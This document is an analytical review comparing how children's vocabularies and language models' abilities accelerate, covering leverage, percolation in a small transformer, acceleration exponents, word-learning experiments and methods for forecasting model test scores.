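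I take it as settled that unchanging learning rules can produce stage-like growth. Whether they do in children depends on how much the words children know help them learn new ones, and curve-fitting is a poor way to measure that.

### How known words help with new ones

The best evidence comes from teaching children words and seeing what happens next. Smith, Jones and colleagues did this in the 2002 experiments mentioned earlier. In the first, which lasted nine weeks, 17-month-olds repeatedly played with unfamiliar objects and heard made-up names for them. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in other ways.

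The children also extended new names for new objects to other things of the same shape, and they began learning real object names outside the laboratory much faster. The second experiment repeated these results and showed that the children needed both parts of the training, the names and the categories based on shape.

This is a clear example of leverage. Many of the object names toddlers learn, such as "cup" and "spoon", apply to things of similar shape. A child who has noticed this can guess what else a new word covers after seeing one example. The experiments are also better evidence than the link between sorting and the spurt, because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. But they chose objects that made the pattern unusually easy to notice, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of an ordinary child's acceleration comes from attention to shape.

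Known words can also narrow down what a new word means. If a child hears "dog chase ball" while watching a dog chase a ball, and knows none of the words, there are six ways to match the three words to the dog, the ball and the chasing. Knowing "dog" leaves two ways, and knowing "ball" as well leaves one. Siskind (1996) built a computer model that compared the situations in which a word occurred and used the words it had already learned to rule out possible meanings for the others. It learned slowly at first and much faster later.

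This helps most with words whose meanings a child can't simply see. In *Hard Words*, Gleitman (2005) argues that children start with easy words, mostly names for concrete things, and use them to work out how sentences are built. Sentence structure then gives them clues to what abstract words mean.

The sounds of known words may also help children learn new ones. *The Development of Early Phonological Networks* compares two accounts of vocabulary growth. Children might learn words that sound like many others in the speech around them, or words that sound like those they already know. The second account better predicted individual children's vocabulary growth, as leverage implies.

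The evidence on meaning points against this view. *Child-oriented word associations improve models of early word learning* finds that links to words a child already knows don't predict well which words the child learns next. Links among words in the child's environment predict better, whether or not the child knows those words yet. This is compatible with the evidence on sounds if sounds help children learn new words and word associations don't. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every link between words helps.

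### Does faster recognition start a loop?

Leverage could also work through speed. A child who recognises "ball" quickly has more time to work out "crate" in "put the ball in the crate". Learning "crate" might then make the child a little quicker with the next sentence.

Frank and colleagues tested this with their combined data on word recognition. Children who recognised words faster when first tested went on to learn words faster. That fits the idea that quick recognition helps children learn words. But large vocabularies might instead make children quicker at recognising words, or some general ability might speed up both recognition and learning.

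A loop would also require that children whose recognition speeds up more show a bigger rise in vocabulary. The researchers called such a loop a "virtuous cycle" and found no sign of it. The estimated link between growth in speed and growth in vocabulary was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02.

The result is strikingly flat, but only 5 of the 26 datasets followed children over time. The analysis also assumed that vocabulary grows in a straight line, which it clearly doesn't. Frank and colleagues accept that they may have missed a connection for these reasons. The result is moderate evidence against a loop through recognition speed, but it doesn't bear on loops through attention to shape or sentence clues.

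### Neural networks that have spurts

Computer simulations can show whether leverage is enough to produce a spurt, because the researcher knows everything that went into them. Plunkett and colleagues (1992) trained a small neural network to produce the label for an artificial image and the image for a label. Both abilities went through a spurt, and comprehension (label to image) was generally ahead of production (image to label), as it is in children. The researchers attributed the spurt to the network's concepts becoming better organised.

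Regier (2005) proposed a related explanation, a model in which similar words interfere with one another early on. As the model learns, it gives more weight to the features that distinguish words, so new words cause less confusion.

Li, Zhao and MacWhinney (2007), in *Dynamic Self-Organization and Early Lexical Development in Children*, objected that most earlier networks learned from invented data, had tiny vocabularies and received a correction after every attempt. Parents rarely correct children that consistently. The paper's model, DevLex-II, learned 591 words taken from parents' speech, without such corrections.

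DevLex-II has three maps, for the sounds a child hears, the meanings of words and the sequences of sounds needed to say them. Each map is a grid of units. When a word comes in, the best-matching unit and its neighbours adjust to match it more closely, so similar words end up near each other. Links between units on different maps grow stronger when those units are active together. Once the maps are well organised, a new word can be put in a suitable place, where it interferes less with the words around it.

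The model showed a clear vocabulary spurt and learned common words and short words earlier. Li and colleagues attribute the spurt partly to the gradual consolidation of the maps and the links between them. Because no one programmed an insight into the model, its spurt makes it plausible that leverage could cause one in children.

But they use "spurt" in the weaker sense, so the network may only have sped up gradually.

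### Can leverage create a speed-up?

The main objection comes from a mathematical model. In *On Leveraged Learning in Lexical Acquisition and Its Relationship to Acceleration*, Mitchell and McMurray (2009) built a simple model in which knowing some words makes others easier to learn, an effect they call leverage. Leverage could change when learning sped up and the shape of the curve, but it couldn't create a speed-up that wouldn't have happened without it. They got the same result when they gave words realistic frequencies.

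Even if each word a child learns makes the next one easier, learning doesn't necessarily speed up. Whether it does depends on how a known word helps.

Suppose the first word needs 10 days of experience, the second 20, the third 30 and so on. Without leverage, the child learns one word every 10 days. Now suppose that each learned word gives all the others a one-off head start of 5 days. The first word still takes 10 days. By then the second has 10 days of experience plus the 5-day head start, so it needs only 5 more days. Each later word also arrives 5 days after the one before it. After the first word, the child learns twice as fast as without leverage but never speeds up further.

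The general version takes one line. Let g be the number of words whose difficulty falls at the point the child has reached, per day of experience, and let c be the head start in days. The rate of learning is then

rate = g / (1 − c × g)

as long as c × g is less than 1. If g is constant, so is the rate. If g rises, the rate rises more steeply than it would without leverage. So a one-off head start can exaggerate acceleration but not create it, just as Mitchell and McMurray concluded.

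If each known word permanently raises the child's speed of learning, learning accelerates even when the words' difficulties are evenly spaced. Suppose each word adds 10% of the original speed, and the first word takes 10 days. The second then takes 9.1 days and the third 8.3. Once the child knows 10 words, a new one takes 5 days, and at 30 words it takes 2.5. Van Geert's equation works like this too, since the number of words gained in each step grows with the number already known.

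Mitchell and McMurray's result therefore depends on treating leverage as a fixed amount of help per word. Some leverage may work that way. Learning "ball" could help once, by settling what "crate" meant in a sentence the child remembers. Attention to shape, however, makes every later example of a new object more informative. The training experiments by Smith and colleagues also suggest that help can last, since the children went on to learn words that no one had taught them in the laboratory.

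Despite this objection, leverage could still be the cause of the speed-up, but the fact that known words help children learn new ones isn't enough on its own to explain acceleration.

A vocabulary curve alone usually can't show whether learning feeds on itself, because differences in timing among words or children can also produce acceleration, as *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition* points out. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much a child learns from one exposure at several vocabulary sizes and several ages.

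### Skills made of other skills

Language models may have leverage of their own. A model that can read code, recall how a library works and keep track of variables has most of what it needs to fix a simple bug. Until it has all three skills, it may fix hardly any such bugs.

As with the ten-digit answers scored by exact match, each component can improve steadily while the combined skill arrives late and then climbs steeply.

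Okawa and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in image generators trained on simple shapes of different colours and sizes. The ability to produce new combinations emerged suddenly because it depended on the product of the separate abilities.

In Arora and Goyal's (2023) theory of language models, a model that fails on each skill with a small probability e fails on a task that combines k skills with a probability of about k × e. Halving e therefore lets the model combine twice as many skills with the same overall failure rate. In the theory, e falls as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, so ordinary scaling steadily increases the number of skills a model can combine. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with k. A thousand skills can make about 500,000 pairs but more than 41 billion groups of four, so a model that handles groups of four can't have practised most of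 them.

Partial credit is harder to give for fixing a bug than for a long sum, where anyone can count the correct digits. A researcher first has to know which skills the task needs and test them separately.

The theory also assumes that models build complex skills out of simpler ones, but the network in Minniti and colleagues' puzzle experiments didn't always do so.

### When separate links join up

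Percolation gives leverage a precise tipping point. The term comes from physics, where it describes how liquid moves through a porous material. If only a few pores are connected, the liquid stays in small pockets. Past a critical number of connections, many pockets join and the liquid can flow all the way through.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a small transformer that learned an invented language. The language had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. A sentence could combine a thing only with properties from its own class, so a telephone could not walk. Each thing was paired with just 15% of the properties in its class. The model had to produce sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences from given words.

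It learned in three phases:

1. Within about 100 training steps, it began to produce grammatical sentences.
2. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs go with which subjects and objects. Accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and the loss fell sharply.
3. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions fit which things. Accuracy had been stuck slightly above 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, and then climbed to between 30% and 35%.

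Performance on unscrambling improved shortly after the second and third phases began. The changes also appeared in smooth metrics, such as the share of words in the right place, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them.

Percolation applies to the third phase. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorising pairs from the training text could have given an accuracy of at most 20%. The model did better than that, so it must have inferred pairs it had never seen. Suppose the training text pairs "man" with "tall" and "stoic", and "lawyer" with "stoic". The shared property links the lawyer to the man, so the model can infer that a lawyer might be tall.

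The more links there are, the more each new one adds. A link between a thing and a property that have no other connections adds one pair. A link between two separate groups, each with 30 things and 30 properties, lets the model combine the things in each group with the properties in the other, which adds 1,800 pairs.

The critical density follows from asking whether a chain of links keeps spreading. Let E be the number of things, K the number of properties (no longer van Geert's carrying capacity) and p the chance that any particular pair is linked. A thing has about p × K properties, and each of those belongs to about p × E things. Going from a thing to its properties and on to other things therefore multiplies the number reached by about p² × E × K. If this is below 1, the chain dies out. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing, so the critical value is

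p = 1 / √(E × K)

The number of links at that point is p × E × K, which equals √(E × K). For one class in the experiment, with 90 things and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs, or a quarter of 1%. That is enough for a large connected group to start forming.

If the model meets new pairs at a steady rate, the number of training steps before the transition should be proportional to √(E × K). Lubana and colleagues kept E fixed and varied K, the number of descriptive properties. Quadrupling K should double the number of steps, and the accuracy curves for descriptions shifted in line with this. The model learned grammar and the rules for verbs at about the same point in training regardless of K, as expected, because neither depends on the number of descriptions.

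This is good evidence for the theory, because it predicted the square root before anyone looked for it in the curves. The theory doesn't predict the training step at which the transition happens, since a model may need to see a pair many times before it learns the link. It also failed to predict the timing for unscrambling. The timing of that transition scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties delayed it by a factor of eight. Lubana and colleagues don't explain this.

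Unfortunately, unscrambling is more like the abilities people want to forecast. Even if we know when a model will grasp an underlying rule, we may not know when it will be able to use the rule for a task. And for a real language model, we usually don't know the relevant things, properties and links.

Percolation also differs from van Geert's equation because it has a critical density, below which there is no large connected group and above which one grows quickly. The accuracy curve changes from flat to rising at that point, which is much closer to a true break. So learning that feeds on itself can produce either a gradual speed-up or a real change of pace, depending on how the pieces connect.

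### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest possible loop includes the people and programs that build AI. Better models help with the research that produces still better models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, relies heavily on this feedback in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All of the update's contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

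If the estimate is right, the first half of the loop exists. But as with children's words, going faster is different from continuing to speed up. A laboratory that becomes twice as fast and stays there makes progress at twice the old rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

Suppose the first advance takes 12 months, and each advance needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each advance also doubles the speed of research, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each advance makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19. AI is speeding up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only when each advance doubles the speed.

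There is evidence that problems do get harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips may be a poor guide to AI research, and the researchers they counted were not getting dramatically more capable every year.

Speed-ups are also hard to measure. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those early-2025 tools were far weaker than today's, so the trial is very weak evidence of how much AI helps now. It is still a good reason to distrust estimates based on researchers' impressions.

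AI research also has limits like van Geert's carrying capacity. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.8. Even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. But the limit can move, as it does when parents adapt to a child. Better models bring in money for more chips and may find ways to learn more from each experiment.

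The case for a feedback loop is therefore stronger than it was when AI contributed little to research, but a single estimate of today's speed-up can't show that progress will keep accelerating. Estimates made the same way for several successive models would be much more informative.

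## Do children and language models speed up in the same way?

A toddler's vocabulary growth can speed up because the toddler is getting better at learning words. But in McMurray's simulation, vocabulary growth speeds up without any such improvement. When a language model's progress speeds up, we can also ask whether the model is getting better at learning. If it learns more from each page of text as training goes on, its early progress is a poor guide to its later progress.

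In August 2026 Frank published an attempt to measure children and models on the same scale and concluded that children speed up a great deal and models don't speed up at all. The conclusion about children is probably right, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures it.

### Buckets and drops

Frank starts from an accumulator model and pictures each word as a bucket that gains a drop every time a child hears the word. In a constant accumulator, all drops are the same size, but in Frank's model they can grow as the child gets older.

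The chance P that a child says a particular word is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the child's ability and δ is the word's difficulty. Ability depends on age:

θ = ξ + κ × log(t / 18) + log H

Here t is age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months, H is the number of waking hours in a month (about 365) and κ is the acceleration exponent.

The equations are easier to follow in terms of odds. If the chance of saying a word is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. In this model the odds grow in proportion to t^κ, so with κ = 1 they double when age doubles. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. By 24 months the child has heard a third more speech than it had at 18 months. If κ is 1, the chance rises only to 13%, but if κ is 12, it rises to 78%.

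This model has no switch from slow to fast learning because the exponent stays the same at every age. This fits with Ganger and Brent's failure to find a true break in most children.

### The evidence from 1,841 children

Frank fitted the model to CDI forms for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. The forms came from five datasets, three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. Each child had at least three forms, because acceleration can't be measured from a single form. A child with many words at 20 months may have learned efficiently all along or sped up recently.

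The average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. It hardly changed when Frank included children with only two forms, or removed the easiest or hardest words from the list. When Frank fixed κ at 1, the model fitted far worse. Its estimates of the age at which half of children say a given word ranged from 5 months to 254 months (about 21 years).

Frank also tested how well models could predict a child's next form, three months ahead, using 371 Norwegian children with at least six forms each. Given five earlier forms, a model with acceleration did better than one without it for 92% of the children. But giving each child a separate exponent didn't improve on using the average for everyone, and with only two earlier forms it made predictions worse. So the evidence that children generally accelerate is much stronger than the evidence about how much any one child accelerates.

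If children learn more from each time they hear a word as they get older, they should need to hear later words fewer times. Frank estimated that children hear about 561,000 words a month, then used transcripts to work out how often a child has heard each word by the age at which half of children say it. This number falls steeply with age. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo.

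This trend is clearest for nouns, where the age at which children learn a word accounts for 38% of the variation in exposures. For verbs, descriptive words and function words, it accounts for 13% or less. Some of the trend is unavoidable, because the ages at which children learn words differ by a factor of only two and a half, while some words are thousands of times as common as others. The number of exposures therefore mostly reflects how common a word is, and a three-year-old who knows a rare word must have learned it from few exposures.

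### Putting a language model on the same scale

For the comparison, Frank trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI designed in 2019. The training text came from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. It included the children's own speech and totaled 24 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age three.

A language model never says its first word, so Frank used surprisal, which is the loss on one particular word. The method, adapted from Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, works like this:

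1. Measure the model's average surprisal for a word, such as "spoon", in about 50 passages that it hasn't trained on. Repeat this after different amounts of training.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of the amount of text on the horizontal axis.
3. At each point on the curve, work out what share of the word's total fall in surprisal has already happened.
4. Turn that share into odds. The exponent is the rate at which the logarithm of the odds rises with the logarithm of the amount of text.

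For a child, the exponent is how fast the log odds of saying a word rise with the logarithm of age. If a child hears speech at a constant rate, age is proportional to the amount heard, so the two exponents have the same units. Four sets of home recordings showed no significant change in the rate at which children heard speech as they got older.

The exponents for 609 words clustered around 1. With an exponent of 1, a model that is halfway to learning a word after 5 million words of text is two-thirds of the way there after 10 million and 80% after 20 million. With an exponent of 12, doubling the text would take it from halfway to more than 99.9%.

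A single training run differs somewhat from a childhood because the model goes through the same text 20 times. Frank also trained 180 models to address this, ten on each of 18 amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words. These also showed no acceleration. The curves that Chang and Bergen had published for four kinds of network trained on books and Wikipedia didn't show any either.

One objection is that Frank got the children's exponents from the bucket equations but the models' from S-shaped curves for single words. To check whether this mattered, Frank fitted S-shaped curves to the share of children saying each word at each age. Combining children who learn a word at different ages flattens the curve, so Frank also estimated a correction by running the same procedure on simulated children.

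| Dataset | Children | Exponent from the bucket equations | Exponent from the models' method | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Language models | | | 1.16 | |

The uncorrected figures are the better check. Frank simulated the children with the bucket equations, so it isn't surprising that the corrected figures agree with them. Even without the correction, the children's exponents are at least five times as large as the models'.

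### Returns on more data

Frank also compared whole learners by the share of the remaining loss that each increase in data removes. The models' loss followed a scaling law with a β of about 0.32, so each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the loss above the floor. The children's return on additional data rose as their vocabularies grew.

The return can rise without children becoming better learners, because they run out of words to learn. Suppose every word on the checklist is equally likely and κ is fixed at 1. The return in Frank's formula is then 0.39 when a child says 10% of the words, 0.72 at half and 0.95 at 90%. Frank notes that this effect can't push the return above 1, so the evidence for acceleration is that children's returns go well above 1.

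The constant return for models isn't quite a separate finding either, because any curve of the form E + B/D^β has a constant return. The result depends on how well that formula fits, and here it fitted almost perfectly.

A single scaling law may not fit as well when models are trained on less text. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 25,000 to 3.2 million words of home recordings. They set criteria for a good fit before looking at the results, and a single scaling law didn't meet them. The training settings also mattered, and in 20 comparisons with other settings, the original ones never performed best. Even after tuning, GPT-2 needed somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 words to beat a program that counts sequences of up to five words. Models this weak are a poor basis for a claim about language models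 in general, though they are the only ones trained on text close to what a child hears.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Frank's paper yet. Feng and Frank's study comes from the same laboratory and doesn't measure acceleration exponents.

### Does a high exponent mean a better learner?

The size of a child's exponent depends on when the clock starts. Frank counts from birth, but newborns probably don't learn words. Frank doesn't make the following adjustment, though it takes only a line of arithmetic. If learning starts at age s, the exponent at age t becomes

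κ × (t − s) / t

If κ is 12 and learning starts at 10 months, the exponent is 12 × 8/18, or about 5, at 18 months and 7 at 24 months. The exponent at 18 months would fall to 1 only if learning started at 16 and a half months, after most children have said their first words. The choice of starting point can therefore more than halve the exponent, but it can't plausibly remove the acceleration.

A deeper problem, also not covered in the paper, is that the exponent κ mixes how fast a child's drops grow with how sharply each word goes from unsaid to said. To go from a 10% chance of saying a word to a 90% chance, a child needs 81 times as much experience if κ = 1, but only 44% more if κ = 12. Real children clearly don't need 81 times as much, so a κ of 1 was bound to fit badly.

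But a constant accumulator doesn't have to be that gradual. In McMurray's model, which Frank treats as the case where κ is 1, every point counts the same, yet the chance that the learner knows a word jumps from 0 to 100% at the threshold. In Frank's equations, raising κ from 1 to 12 for every child is equivalent to keeping accumulation constant and making the random variation in learning a twelfth as large on a logarithmic scale, so we can't distinguish between the two from the checklists alone.

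Frank acknowledges part of this problem. In a version where some words separate learners more sharply than others, the exponents were somewhat higher, and Frank warns that they are not directly comparable with the originals.

Differences in how much speech children hear give some reason to believe that the drops grow. Frank estimated these differences from 42 children. A typical child hears 1.7 times as much speech as a child one standard deviation below the typical rate. If the drops stayed the same size, the child who hears less would not reach a typical 18-month-old's vocabulary until 31 months. In Frank's data, a child one standard deviation below average in overall efficiency reaches it at about 21 or 22 months. So either later experience counts for more, or the amount of speech a child hears matters much less than accumulator models assume.

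The comparison with language models has a similar weakness. A child's exponent comes from an all-or-nothing metric, since a parent either ticks a word or doesn't, while a model's exponent comes from surprisal, which is smooth. Frank's check used the same kind of curve for both but kept these different metrics.

The reverse check would be to count a word as learned once its surprisal falls below some cutoff, then plot the share of the ten models that have learned it. If the models learned at roughly the same pace, that share would jump from none to all over a small increase in text. Their exponent could then be far above 1, even though the models had not changed.

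Children may well speed up more than these models do, but exponents of 12 for children and 1 for the models are not good evidence that the difference is twelvefold.

### Children who start English late

Even if children do become better learners, we can't tell why from the exponent. Frank suggests that they improve because they mature and because the language they already know helps them learn more. Age and experience increase together in ordinary children, and no one can ethically hold either one fixed. The work on word recognition has the same problem, and Frank and colleagues told their reviewers that their data don't support strong conclusions about cause.

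International adoption partly separates the effects of cognitive development from those of experience with a language. *Disentangling the effects of cognitive development and linguistic expertise* (Snedeker, Geren and Shafto, 2012) followed nine children adopted by American families between the ages of about two and a half and five and a half. The children came from China and Russian-speaking countries, and most could speak in sentences of four or five words in their first language. After adoption, they heard almost only English at home. The comparison group was fourteen children adopted by the age of 16 months. Parents in both groups filled in the CDI for about a year.

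Once they knew about 20 English words, the older children at first learned 85 words a month and the younger ones 23. The younger children then sped up, while the older ones slowed down slightly.

This is hard to explain if vocabulary depends only on how much English a child has heard. The older children knew an average of 54 English words at their first assessment, about 1.3 months after they arrived. At Frank's average rate, they would have heard roughly 730,000 words of English by then. An ordinary 18-month-old also says about 50 words, but has heard about 10 million. Snedeker and colleagues make a related argument against McMurray's model: if words simply accumulated, the older children, having heard so little English, should have started slowly and then sped up as the younger ones did.

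The older children had other advantages, since they could already pronounce words and had names for many things in another language. So the study can't separate the effects of maturing from those of having learned a first language. Snedeker and colleagues also list time in an orphanage as a difference between the groups, although they think it is an implausible reason for learning faster.

The slowdown is less certain than the fast start. Several of the older children had learned nearly every word on the checklist, and a checklist misses more of a child's words as vocabulary grows. Their actual vocabulary growth may have stayed steady or even sped up. The sample was also small, with only nine children.

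In other ways the two groups were very similar. Both began with social words such as "bye-bye", then learned mostly nouns, and added more verbs later. Both began combining words when they knew about 80 and did so regularly when they knew about 230. Three- and four-year-olds already have the idea of an action, so immaturity can't be the main reason verbs come late. The order in which the children learned words fits Gleitman's view that children use easy words to learn harder ones.

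The exceptions were words for the past and future, such as "yesterday", and words for feelings and behaviour, such as "hungry" and "careful", which the older children learned more quickly. Maturity or a first language probably does help with these words.

A language model doesn't mature during a training run, so only the kind of acceleration that comes from knowing more could carry over from children to models.

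### Do they learn in the same order?

If models learned words in roughly the same order as children, that would be some sign that they learn in a similar way. Chang and Bergen compared the two for 611 words from the CDI. They counted a word as learned once a model's surprisal for it had fallen halfway from the level for random guessing to the lowest level the model reached.

The models learned words in an almost entirely different order from children. Their first words included "a", "and", "of" and "the", and their last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "yum". Children start with words like "ball", "daddy" and "woof", and learn "if" and "which" late. How often a word occurs in the training text explained more than 90% of the variation in when models learned it, while word frequency explained about 1% in children. Children also learned short words and words for concrete things earlier, whereas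 the models learned longer words earlier and concreteness made no difference.

The figure of 1% understates the effect of frequency within individual types of word, because children learn some very common words, such as "if", late. Among nouns alone, frequency matters a great deal. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) finds a strong link in Spanish, where children tend to learn a noun earlier the more often they hear it. Once the analysis controlled for frequency, adding a language model's surprisal at the noun did not reliably improve predictions of when children learn it.

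Chang and Bergen also found that the models learned in stages. Early in training, the models' predictions came to match each word's overall frequency, regardless of context. Next they came close to matching how often words follow one another in pairs, and only later did the models make fuller use of context. For a rare word like "lollipop", predictions in the first stage were worse than random guessing. So a learner can pass through stages in what it knows without its exponent rising above 1.

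Children and language models seem more alike in the order in which they learn grammar. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 with different random seeds and tested them on 96 language skills every 100 steps. The copies tended to learn the skills in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74.

For three of these skills, they compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years, using samples of the children's speech. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". Of the 48 models, 46 learned the skills in the same order.

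This similarity is weaker than it sounds. The test for relative clauses checked whether the model chose a singular or plural verb correctly. A model can often get this right by matching the verb to the nearest noun, but the models did no better than chance when that shortcut gave the wrong answer. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, show how easy such tests can be. They trained two very simple programs on speech to children, one that counts sequences of five words and one that counts sequences of five parts of speech. On 11 of 23 sets of questions in a popular grammar test, at least one of these programs beat a neural network trained on the same text.

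Evanson and colleagues found that the skills models finished learning last had begun to improve within the first 300 training steps, along with the rest. The models learned all the skills in parallel, but at different speeds. Someone who recorded only the step at which a model mastered each skill would see the skills appear one after another, and might conclude that the model had to master one before it could start learning the next.

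### Learning a word from a few sentences

A preschooler who picks up the word "ibex" at the zoo has learned how to learn words. There is some evidence that language models can learn how to do this too.

In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (2021), Weber, Bruni and colleagues studied words such as "ever" and "any", which fit only in certain contexts. "Nobody has ever been there" is fine, but "Somebody has ever been there" is not. They trained an older type of network on Wikipedia and counted how many examples of each of nine contexts it saw before nearly mastering that context. The rarer the context, the fewer examples the network needed, with a correlation of 0.89. They concluded that the network was using what it had already learned.

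This could partly be a matter of arithmetic, as with Frank's count of exposures. The most common setting occurred about 70 times as often as the rarest, so even if the network had learned all nine at the same moment, it would have seen far fewer examples of the rare ones.

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence. It describes Minnow, a method for training small models to learn new words from context. In each exercise, the model read several sentences in which the same word had been replaced by a blank symbol, then had to predict another sentence that used it. One sentence might be about people who "[blank] on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The symbol was the same in every exercise, whatever the word, so the model couldn't memorise a meaning for it and had to work one out from the sentences.

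One set of models practised on 7,790 words from speech to children. The training text came to about 6 million words and punctuation marks, similar to what a child hears in a year. In the test, the models read four sentences for each of four words they had never practised, then had to choose which of the four belonged in another sentence. They got 72% right, where guessing would give 25%. Llama-3 8B, a much larger model from Meta trained on vastly more text but without this kind of practice, got 71%.

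This is the nearest counterpart in language models to Smith and colleagues' experiments with toddlers. In both, the learner practised on many words and then needed only a few examples of a new one. The language-model result also shows that a model doesn't need an enormous amount of text to learn this way, if the training rewards it for doing so.

But there are important differences. A model could sometimes pass the test by matching topics, for instance by grouping a sentence about snow with others about snow. It also learned one word at a time from text alone, without objects or people. And it didn't store the new word in its parameters, so it lost the word once the example sentences were no longer in its input, whereas the preschooler may still know "ibex" the next day.

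The same distinction limits what Frank's result shows. The exponents near 1 describe how training builds up knowledge of words in a model's parameters. They don't measure how well a model can use the text in its context, an ability that can improve quickly when induction heads form. Llama-3 8B's score shows that ordinary training can also produce this ability, at least with far more text than a child ever hears. A model could therefore have an exponent of 1 and still become much better at picking up new words from context.

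Researchers could test whether the learner itself speeds up more directly in language models than in children. They could save copies of one model at different points in training and give each copy the same few sentences containing an invented word. They could then measure how well each copy uses the word with the sentences in its prompt, and how much it retains after a few steps of training on them. If later copies retained more from the same sentences, the model itself would have become a faster learner.

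## Can smooth metrics predict when a model will pass a task?

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, so a developer can often predict it before training a large model. The model's abilities are harder to predict. Most forecasting methods start with something that improves smoothly, such as loss, and convert it into a test score. These methods work fairly well on tasks that smaller models can already partly do, but forecasters have much less evidence when every existing model scores no better than chance.

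### Predicting loss, then converting it into a score

The most common method has two steps. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight multiple-choice tests. They trained 16 small models, combining four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the computation used for the two large models.

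For the first step, they measured each small model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions and fitted a scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. In the second step, they plotted the small models' test scores against their losses and fitted an S-shaped curve. To forecast the large model's score, they used the formula to calculate its loss from N and D, then read the matching score off the curve.

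An invented example shows how errors grow along the way. Suppose each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The loss starts well above 1 and falls towards a floor of 0.5, and the score depends on the loss like this:

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(20 × (L − 0.8)))

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the forecaster's predicted loss is 5% too high.

| Training text (billions of words) | Loss | Score | Predicted score if the predicted loss is 5% too high | Error in points |
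|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 27.4% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 62.5% | 48.3% | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 92.5% | 86.4% | 6.1 |

The same 5% error doesn't change the smallest model's score, but it lowers the score at 1 trillion words by 14 points. At the steepest part of the curve, each 0.01 change in loss changes the score by nearly 4 points.

The second step can go wrong even if the predicted loss is exactly right. Suppose the forecaster has scores from only the two smaller models, 25.0% and 27.4%. Curves a quarter steeper or a quarter shallower than the true one, with their midpoints shifted slightly, also pass through both scores. For the model trained on 1,000 billion words, the steeper curve predicts 78% and the shallower one 47%.

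Bhagia and colleagues did better than this on most of their tests. On four of the eight, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, their predictions for both large models were within 2 points. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the predicted loss for the smaller of the two models was off by 7.0% and the predicted score by 16.9%.

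An accurate loss prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate score prediction, or vice versa. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on one test was off by 0.9% and the predicted score by 7.8%. On another test, the predicted loss was off by 18.5% but the predicted score by 4.7%.

### Predicting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method adds errors unnecessarily. They fitted test scores directly to the amount of training computation, C:

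−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 10%, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side. The score then rises to 32%, 56% and 75%, so it climbs quickly at first and levels off near 100%.

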